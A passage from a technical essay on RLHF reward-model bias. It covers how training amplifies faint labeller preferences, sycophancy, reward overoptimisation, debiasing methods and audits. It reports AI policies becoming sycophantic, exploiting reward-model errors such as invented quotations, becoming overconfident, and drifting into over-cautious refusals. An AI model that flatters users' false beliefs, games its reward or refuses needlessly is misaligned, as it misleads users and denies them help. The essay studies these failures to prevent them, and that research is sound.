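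$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]}{Z(x)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Since $Z(x)$ is positive, the feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting policy, whatever the reason for that covariance.

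The same result is easier to use in terms of odds. Let $p$ be the feature's starting share and $p'$ its share after training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over starting responses with and without the feature. Then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

### What a 55% preference becomes

Suppose labellers prefer responses with some feature 55% of the time, all else equal, and 20% of the starting policy's responses have it. A reward model that accurately learns this preference scores responses with the feature 0.20 higher, so $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.20/\beta}$.

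| KL coefficient β | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of responses with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The setting in the last row is not extreme. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses a default β of 0.05, although the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, which preference data often do not determine. The labellers' faint preference is not a mistake, and the reward model reproduces it correctly, yet the policy ends up showing the feature almost all the time.

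The example assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, and that the rest of the score varies in the same way with and without the feature. The second assumption matters more. Training also magnifies every other score difference, so a small bias is outweighed whenever it conflicts with a strong preference. If including the feature means leaving out something that labellers prefer 80% of the time, the response's score rises by 0.20 for the feature and falls by 1.39 for the omission, so training makes such responses rarer. The features most likely to spread are those a policy can add without leaving out anything labellers prefer, such as a compliment at the start or bold text.

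The change in a feature's share also depends on its starting share, $p$. The change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively vanishes when the starting policy nearly always gives the same kind of answer. This holds for weak optimisation, but strong enough optimisation can make even a rare feature common. A feature in one response in a thousand would rise to about 5% of responses at β = 0.05 and 45% at β = 0.03.

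### When growth stalls or reverses

As optimisation gets stronger, the feature's share changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score under the *current* policy:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(g, r).$$

The feature's spread stalls once nearly every response has it, because it then hardly varies between responses. The spread also stops if responses without the feature score as well as those with it.

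Stronger optimisation can reverse a bias towards agreement if the best corrections score higher than the agreeing responses. Suppose every response that agrees with a user's mistake scores 1. Most corrections are dull and score 0, but one in 20 is excellent and scores 3. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.15, and weak optimisation favours it, raising its share from 20% to 26% at β = 1. Stronger optimisation reduces that share to 8% at β = 0.5 and almost to zero at β = 0.2, because most of the policy's responses are now excellent corrections. Strong optimisation can instead favour agreement if a few of the agreeing responses have exceptionally high scores.

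Strong optimisation makes auditing harder. When optimisation is weak, the change in share is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average score, divided by β. A developer can estimate this change from a modest sample of the starting policy's responses. When optimisation is strong, the result depends on the highest-scoring responses, which such a sample may not contain.

### Best-of-N sampling

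For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact counterpart. Let $U(y)$ be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties, choosing the best of N changes the feature's share by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big).$$

Raising N has a weaker effect than lowering β. If the rest of the score in the 55% example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, picking the best of 16 responses raises the feature's share from 20% to about 26%, and picking the best of 1,000 raises it to about 32%.

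Best-of-N has less effect because it stays closer to the starting policy. Its KL divergence from that policy is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The ideal policy at β = 0.1 has a divergence of about $1/(2\beta^2) = 50$. Best-of-N would need an impossibly large number of samples to match that.

### From labellers' choices to average scores

Shapira and colleagues also trace the score gap back to the labellers. Consider pairs in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and let $P$ be the probability that labellers prefer the agreeing one. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, then the average score of agreeing responses minus that of corrections equals

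$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

This is an average of log odds, so it can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so servile that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.09, so their average score is lower than that of corrections.

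Training on these scores reduces agreement only when β is above about 10, which is hardly any optimisation. At lower values, the policy drops the servile responses and produces more of the ordinary agreeing ones. With β = 0.1 and a starting share of 20%, agreement reaches 93%. The average gap is convenient for proofs, but it is better to measure the ratio $m_1/m_0$ at the β that developers plan to use.

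When the choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the guarantee weakens. If all the preference rates, true and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and the model's predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the score gap is at least $B - \varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With $\delta = 0.1$, an average error of one percentage point could remove at most 0.11 of a bias of 0.20. An error of two points could remove up to 0.22, which is more than the bias, so the theorem would no longer guarantee a gap. A faint bias in the labels may therefore produce no score gap, although the theorem also allows the error to enlarge the gap.

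There is some evidence that labellers favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts, because they may believe a mistake in the prompt. Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues give this mixed support. People judged answers to their own prompts in both Arena and Community Alignment, but only the Arena votes favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims.

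### Testing the prediction on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, telling the language model to support the user in half and to be accurate in the other half. They scored the responses with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

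The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with a similar share for all three reward models. On most prompts, then, the scores favoured correction. By the covariance rule, weak optimisation, at least, should make the policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling from a separate policy, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. As N grew, the chosen responses agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This is a reasonable test because the prompts had been sorted using responses from other language models. A version of the same policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training. This comparison is weaker evidence because they took both versions ready-made and did not control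 what the training rewarded.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two instructions changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, so some of the score gap may reflect a preference for encouraging language, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

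### Reward overoptimisation

In the 55% example, the reward model accurately reflects the labellers' preferences. Policy training can also magnify a reward model's errors, so that the score keeps rising even as the responses become less appealing to the labellers. Researchers call this reward overoptimisation.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels were too expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked both scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

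Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. They chose the first formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formulas also show how much room there is for error. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at a quarter of the KL divergence at which all the gains have gone. With reinforcement learning it peaks at about 14% of that divergence.

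Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is random noise in the proxy's scores, which leads training to favor some responses that scored well by chance. This reduces the gain in the gold score, but under simple assumptions about the noise it can't make that score fall. The fall probably comes from the second cause, responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was always the better one in the training pairs, the proxy learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in those pairs. Gao and colleagues had seen this with InstructGPT policies, and the length gains that Singhal and colleagues measured under PPO look similar.

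*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the pattern and may have made it worse.

The other extension concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. The idea is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $2M$ draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with $M$. Under this idealised law, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter and the useful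 KL divergence by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, though $\ln M$ without the square root often fitted nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighted sampled responses, but did not train policies.

None of these experiments captures any difference between the labels and what people actually want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues point out in their own experiments. If the gold model has the labellers' bias toward some feature, a policy that shows the feature 93% of the time may get an excellent gold score. A developer could therefore find no overoptimisation even though the policy is badly biased.

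### How a nearly perfect reward model can fail

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on held-out pairs, but a reward model with a very high average can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose that a reward model gives every response the correct score of 0, except for one kind of response that the starting policy produces once in 10,000 times. Those responses should score −1, but the reward model gives them +1. Only about one held-out pair in 5,000 contains such a response, so the error barely affects the measured accuracy. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the bad responses by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, and they make up 69% of the trained policy's output.

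If a reward model mistakenly scores a fraction $\epsilon$ of starting responses $c$ points above the rest, those responses make up at least half of the output once β falls to about $c/\ln(1/\epsilon)$. However small the average error, it dominates if β is small enough. But for a fixed β and a limited $c$, a rare enough error does little harm. Fluri, Lang and colleagues, whose work Ackermann and colleagues cite, conclude in the title of a 2025 paper that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one.

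Ackermann and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses can mislead later policies, even with unlimited data of that kind. A reward model of limited capacity can't match the labellers everywhere, so training makes it most accurate on the responses that were common in the data. Once the policy has moved away from those responses, a reward model fitted to its new ones would be more accurate on them.

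They try to correct this without new labels, by giving more weight to training pairs that the current policy would be more likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a small model, the policy's summaries beat reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, according to a gold model. The reweighting may account for little of this gain, because they raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million into 1.01. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

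### What limits the drift

Developers choose β, and a moderate value can limit the effect of weak preferences while strong ones still have a large effect. To keep the 55% bias from more than doubling the odds of its feature, a developer needs a β of at least $0.20/\ln 2 \approx 0.29$. At that setting, an 80% preference for better answers still multiplies their odds by about 120. However, it also limits the effect of preferences that are real but weak.

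Stopping training early also limits drift. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping sooner, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. A very small β therefore need not produce the extreme policy that the formula describes if training ends well before the policy gets there.

Limits designed to prevent overoptimisation are too loose to stop a bias that the labellers share. If the score has a standard deviation of 1, the law from Aouad and colleagues suggests that 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 12.6, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. At that β, the feature's share in the 55% example still rises from 20% to 41%.

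Developers can also collect new preferences on the policy's own responses and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with small models, using a gold model to supply the labels. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point. Keeping the data from all rounds worked best. Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

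Wolf and colleagues also found that policies did best when each round restarted from the original policy. Those that continued from an overoptimised policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

Fresh data correct mistakes that labellers can see. If a reward model has learned that longer is always better, labellers can correct it when they compare a 900-word answer with a 600-word one. But if the labellers favour a feature 55% of the time, each new round of data will confirm the reward model's 0.20 bonus for that feature. Wolf and colleagues could not test this, because their gold model both supplied the labels and defined success.

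Repeated rounds of training can make such a bias worse. If each round starts from the previous round's policy and measures the KL penalty from it, the feature's odds are multiplied by $e^{0.20/\beta}$ each round. Ten rounds at β = 1 then have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, and raise the feature's frequency from 20% to 65%. Restarting each round from the original policy avoids this build-up.

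New preference data also become less informative about a feature as it spreads. If 20% of responses have the feature, 32% of random pairs contain one response with it and one without, but that share falls to about 13% when 93% of responses have it. Developers who wait until nearly every response has the feature may have to write responses without it to find out whether labellers wanted it.

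## Which debiasing methods carry over

Developers of reward models can adapt most of the methods researchers use to correct classifiers that rely on the wrong features. The methods differ mainly in what a developer must know beforehand: which group each example belongs to, which feature causes the bias, or how to edit an input so that only that feature changes. Most of the adapted methods reduce the bias they target, but it is much harder to show that they improve the policy trained with the reward model.

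### Remedies that need group labels

In the example of cows and camels, the animal and the ground together define four groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so the two big groups (cows on grass, camels on sand) dominate. Reweighting counts the rare examples more heavily, until the ground no longer predicts the animal. Group-robust training, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2020, minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

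$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}(\theta) \mid \text{group } g\big].$$

A classifier that looks only at the ground does terribly on cows on sand, so this objective pushes it towards some other feature.

For preference data, the groups could be the pairs the longer response won and the pairs the shorter one won. Suppose the responses differ only in length, and the reward model scores the longer one $d$ higher. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(d)$ in the first group and $-\ln\sigma(-d)$ in the second. The larger loss is minimized at $d = 0$, whether the longer response won 60% or 95% of the time. Giving the two groups equal total weight also leads to $d = 0$.

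Both methods therefore assume that the feature should not matter, which is right for grass but doubtful for length. Length balancing, the simplest version for preference data, had mixed results when Singhal and colleagues tried it. It did worse in a later test by Bu and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues include in their survey. The resulting policy won 25% of comparisons with an ordinary one and lost 45%, and its answers were shorter than before training. A developer could define finer groups, such as "the shorter response won on a prompt that asks for detail", but somebody would have to label the prompts. The guarantee also covers only the groups that the developer defined in advance.

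### Remedies that need a named bias

If developers can name the bias, they can train a separate model to absorb it. In natural language inference, they might first train a hypothesis-only model, then add its log odds to those of the full model while the full model is learning. The full model gains little from clues that the first model already supplies, so it mostly learns other things. The developers then discard the hypothesis-only model. The equivalent for preferences is

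$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\Delta r_{\text{main}} + \Delta r_{\text{bias}}\big),$$

where each $\Delta r$ is a score difference and only $r_{\text{main}}$ goes on to train the policy. If length and quality are independent given the label, the bias model can take the 0.41 due to length and leave the main model the 1.39 due to quality. If they always rise together, the division between the two models is arbitrary.

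ODIN, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, explicitly separates length from the rest of the reward. Its reward model has two outputs, or heads, on top of one network. Training fits their sum to the recorded choices, while pushing one head to correlate with length and the other not to. Developers then use only the second head to train the policy. Lamparth and colleagues report that this head's correlation with length fell to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy, and that the resulting policies scored higher than ordinary ones at the same response length.

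Other teams have had less success with ODIN. Bu and colleagues' version won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%, although its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261). Kim and colleagues got a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, against 19.0% for the ordinary policy. But their ODIN policy also did worse than the policy they had started from, so the training may have failed. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length head and lets the prompt determine how much it counts. It won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens. This result comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that length is informative on some prompts and misleading on others.

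Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose post-hoc calibration, which needs no retraining. They score a large set of responses, fit a smooth curve that predicts the score from length alone, and subtract that prediction from each score. Lamparth and colleagues report that this raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained on the calibrated scores also gained 7 to 9.5 points in length-controlled win rate.

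The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length. It also fits one curve to responses from many different prompts, which can create a bias where none existed. Suppose two responses to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two responses to another prompt have 500 and 600 words and both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score on either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.47 per 100 words. Subtracting that line penalises the longer response on both prompts. The gap between the prompts may be meaningless, because preference data don't determine the constant $C(x)$ for each prompt.

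### Remedies that need a way to edit the input

If developers can change a feature without changing the correct label, they can teach the model that the feature is irrelevant. Counterfactual augmentation does this one feature at a time. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) mixes responses from different prompts and aims to cover every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

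One method adds to each record the chosen and rejected responses from two other records picked at random. That makes six responses and 15 possible pairs, of which 14 are new. A response written for the record's prompt is labelled as better than one that wasn't, and two responses written for other prompts are labelled as a tie. This extends the random pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried, which produced only one kind of new pair and no ties. The rule assumes that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own prompt, which is usually true, but not if the labeller rejected it for being dangerous.

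Suppose that exactly one response in each original pair contains bold text, and that the bold response wins 80% of the time. In the new pairs, winners and losers are equally likely to contain bold text. If a developer adds all 14 new pairs and counts a tie as half a win, the bold response wins only about 53% of the pairs in which bold text varies.

But the augmented data still contains the original pairs, and the response with bold text wins 80% of those. A flexible enough model could learn to ignore bold text when a response is off-topic and reward it when both are on-topic, which is nearly always the case in policy training. Liu and colleagues argue that their augmentation removes the causal link between such features and the preference, but their argument doesn't rule out a model learning this.

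The method still raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma 2 from 80.61% to 84.15%. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, one of the largest gains for any method in this section, and its answers were shorter. Lamparth and colleagues note that accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell by about four points, and that the evidence comes from one model family and includes no estimate of uncertainty.

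Ties can also isolate a single feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, edit a response so that only an irrelevant feature changes, then train on the pair with each version equally likely to be the winner. If $m$ is the score difference between the versions, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big],$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Unlike counterfactual pairs in which the feature always loses, ties don't teach the model that the feature is bad. A tie on which the model is already indifferent teaches it nothing, so Moya and colleagues train only on the ties with the largest $|m|$.

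They tested this by training a language model with 1 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation. In one task, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age predicted the right choice in training but the wrong one in testing. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In another task, safe answers usually had more emojis than unsafe ones in training and fewer in testing. Accuracy there was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

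Exact edits are especially important for this method, and both tasks allowed them. If an edit accidentally makes a response worse, a good reward model will score the two versions very differently. The selection rule will then pick that pair first, and training on it will teach the model to ignore a real difference. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties for ordinary text.

Edited pairs can also correct a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues use the list of numbers $h$ that the network computes just before the score. They average $h$ over long versions of some answers and over short versions, and take the difference between the averages, scaled to length one, as a direction $p$. They then compute the score from

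$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

which contains no information along that direction.

This corrected much of the bias against verbose solutions in the newer reward models. With padded correct solutions, the AllenAI model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. Accuracy with concise solutions hardly changed, and average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

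Applying the same procedure to hedged and plain answers almost entirely removed the 22.6-point penalty for hedging a correct answer. It also weakened a reasonable preference for plain answers. On MMLU questions that the four newer models got right, they scored the plain version above the hedged one at least 95% of the time before the procedure, but only 63% to 75% of the time afterwards.

Fein and colleagues could not use the method to reduce sycophancy, meaning agreement with users' wrong suggestions, without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other problem. This makes sense, since the two kinds of agreement look alike and differ only in whether the user is right.

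### Choosing what may count

Instead of naming the features to remove, developers can name the features they want to allow. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude into a rubric of 329 items, of which they used 89. A language model scores a response on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y).$$

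They fit the weights $w_k$ to rankings of responses made by language models following the same principles, not by human labellers. In one version, they also constrain the signs, so that a desirable behaviour can't have a negative weight and an undesirable one can't have a positive weight.

Without the constraint, the weight on sycophancy was positive for one of the three models, Gemma, even though the principles discourage sycophancy. This would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model, but here the developers could see the weight and change it. As they increased the penalty, the trained policies' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like it, and this also held for kinds of text that were not in the training data. A sign constraint alone would be milder, since it would generally stop such a weight at zero.

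Gaebler and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the rankings to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of this bias, while those trained with the rubric picked up little. The rubric worked about as well without sign constraints, so the protection came from restricting the reward to the rubric's features. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender benefited, so it could not directly express the stereotype.

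The policies in these experiments learned from the highest-scoring responses in a fixed pool. RLHF policies search for new high-scoring responses, so the results don't show how well the rubric would work in RLHF. An RLHF policy could also learn to exploit errors made by the model that applies the rubric.

### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Nearly all of these methods remove one feature's influence and leave the rest of the reward model alone. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) shows a problem with this approach in image classifiers. When a dataset contains two shortcuts and training suppresses one, the classifier relies more on the other. For example, if developers stop a classifier from using grass to identify cows, it might start to use the farmer standing next to the cow.

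Lamparth and colleagues tested whether this also happens in RLHF. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
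|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions with no answer options, and the policy had to state the probability that its answer was right. The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and more often wrong. The policy's confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. None of this happened at $\lambda = 0$, so the cause was the penalty rather than RLHF in general. The problem did not appear on MMLU, which is multiple-choice.

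Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their explanation, a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes up words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The reward model in question has many other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. An independent audit they cite tested 17 features and found 10 that the reward model scored favourably but a stronger language model rated unfavourably, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations.

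The experiment shows the harm more clearly than the mechanism. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, of which 0.15 came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. The team didn't test whether confidence affected the scores more once the penalty was in place. They also didn't check whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often, although they think this unlikely. The fall in accuracy is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52 at $\lambda = 8$. The experiment also covered only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

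Some further evidence points to substitution. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Miao and colleagues (2025) of a similar length penalty on three other language models, in which the policies drifted into over-cautious refusals. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty might encourage endorsement. In the main experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

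### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues classify a remedy's outcome by comparing a policy trained on the original reward model with one trained on the corrected model. The table paraphrases their classification.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
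| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They also raise the problem that the outcome can depend on the data used to fit the remedy, such as whether people or a language model supplied the labels. The categories are a little crude because any change in another unwanted feature counts as a side effect, so a remedy for length that also reduced flattery would be a "success with a side effect".

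Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on this set can always distinguish success, with or without a side effect, from substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true quality of every response.

Their proof uses a reward model that adds up three features: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, and the remedy removes length from the sum. In the audit distribution the three features are unrelated, so the remedy looks perfect. In the policy's own responses they may be related, and by the covariance rule, a reward for length also moves whatever covaries with length. If the features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, removing length changes the trained policy's average on each of the other features by

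$$-\frac{\text{its correlation with length}}{\beta}.$$

The following table applies this with $\beta = 1$ to four starting policies. (The original proof has confidence falling in the second and third rows. The signs here make it rise, and the argument works either way.)

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
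|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting policy. They use the same reward model, remedy and audit data, so their audit scores are the same.

Audits can still be useful, because the theorem shows only that they can fail. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with the results of PPO. An audit can also work if its responses all come from the starting policy. A developer who knows $\beta$ can then weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the trained policy will do,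 although this becomes unreliable under strong optimisation.

A second theorem states that it would be enough to measure true quality and every other unwanted feature in the responses of both trained policies (the policy-induced distributions). This is nearly true by definition, since those quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is still useful in practice because it tells developers what to measure, though it doesn't make true quality any easier to measure.

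### Testing the published methods again

Lamparth and colleagues applied two of the methods above, calibration and removing a length direction, to the same five reward models. Each model chose the best of 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. The table shows the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt, then the length-controlled win rate of the corrected model's choices against the uncorrected model's choices.

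| Reward model | Correlation before | After removing the direction | After calibration | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
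| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Calibration worked as intended on the pooled responses to all prompts, where the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. All four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, which is the risk of fitting one curve to many prompts.

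On school mathematics problems, the leftover bias instead favoured longer answers. Calibration lowered the average accuracy of the chosen solutions from 62.1% to 61.2%, and from 71.5% to 67.9% for the AllenAI model. Removing the direction raised the average to 62.8%.

Removing the direction did better overall, but it made the AllenAI model's choices worse on AlpacaEval, and most of the differences in win rate are small. The comparison isn't quite neutral, since Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers and developed the method that did better. They also ran calibration at a standard setting without tuning it to each reward model. Neither test measured confidence, sycophancy or any other feature, so the failures could be substitution or overcorrection.

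Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. True quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, though the evidence for two of these comes from the tests just described. Another 12, including ODIN, *RRM* and the reward-model ensembles, reported a better policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the remedy's effect on the quality of a trained policy. None measured the policy's confidence.

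The 30 methods may still work. *RRM* reports a 19-point gain in win rate, which is good evidence of improvement even if something else got worse. The standard is also demanding, since a method can miss it just because nobody took the necessary measurement.

### Checks a remedy should pass

The following checks draw mostly on the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues.

1. Measure the targeted bias among responses to the same prompt. Include prompts on which the feature is useful, such as requests for detail, to see whether the remedy has removed too much.

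2. Train one policy on the original reward model and one on the corrected version, with everything else equal. Best-of-N is a cheap substitute, but the best of 64 responses involves a KL divergence of at most about 3.2, so a remedy can pass that test and still fail under stronger optimisation. Use several seeds, and at least two starting policies from different model families.

3. Judge quality by something other than the reward model, and on more than one kind of task. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who had tested only MMLU would have reported a success.

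4. Measure other features in both policies' responses. Length, confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, and formatting and refusals are sensible additions. Choose the list before seeing the results and publish it.

5. Compare the spread of scores before and after. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from one Skywork model, the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses fell from 20.2 to 5.2, while its accuracy hardly changed. At the same $\beta$, smaller differences mean much weaker optimisation, so the new policy might look less biased only because training changed it less.

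6. If quality falls, apply the remedy at partial strength. If some weaker version improves on the original, the full remedy overshot. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality that the developers should have kept.

Passing all six shows only that a remedy avoided substitution among the listed features. To check a new feature, the developers would have to go back and measure it in both policies' responses.

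## Where the analogy with outer alignment breaks down

Supervised learning minimises an average loss over a dataset $D$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\text{loss}(\theta;\,x,y)\big].$$

The dataset is therefore part of the objective, and a biased dataset looks like a straightforward failure of outer alignment. A classifier that detects cows by looking for grass achieves a low average loss, so the fault lies in the choice of $D$. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues more generally in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that if training successfully optimises its objective, any failure to generalise from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure.

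If he is right, all five findings describe outer misalignment, and dataset-bias researchers have studied it for years under another name. But an objective can be incomplete without being wrong. In the example where quality and length always rose together, every label was correct, so the objective allowed the right answer but didn't require it.

### Sorting the five findings

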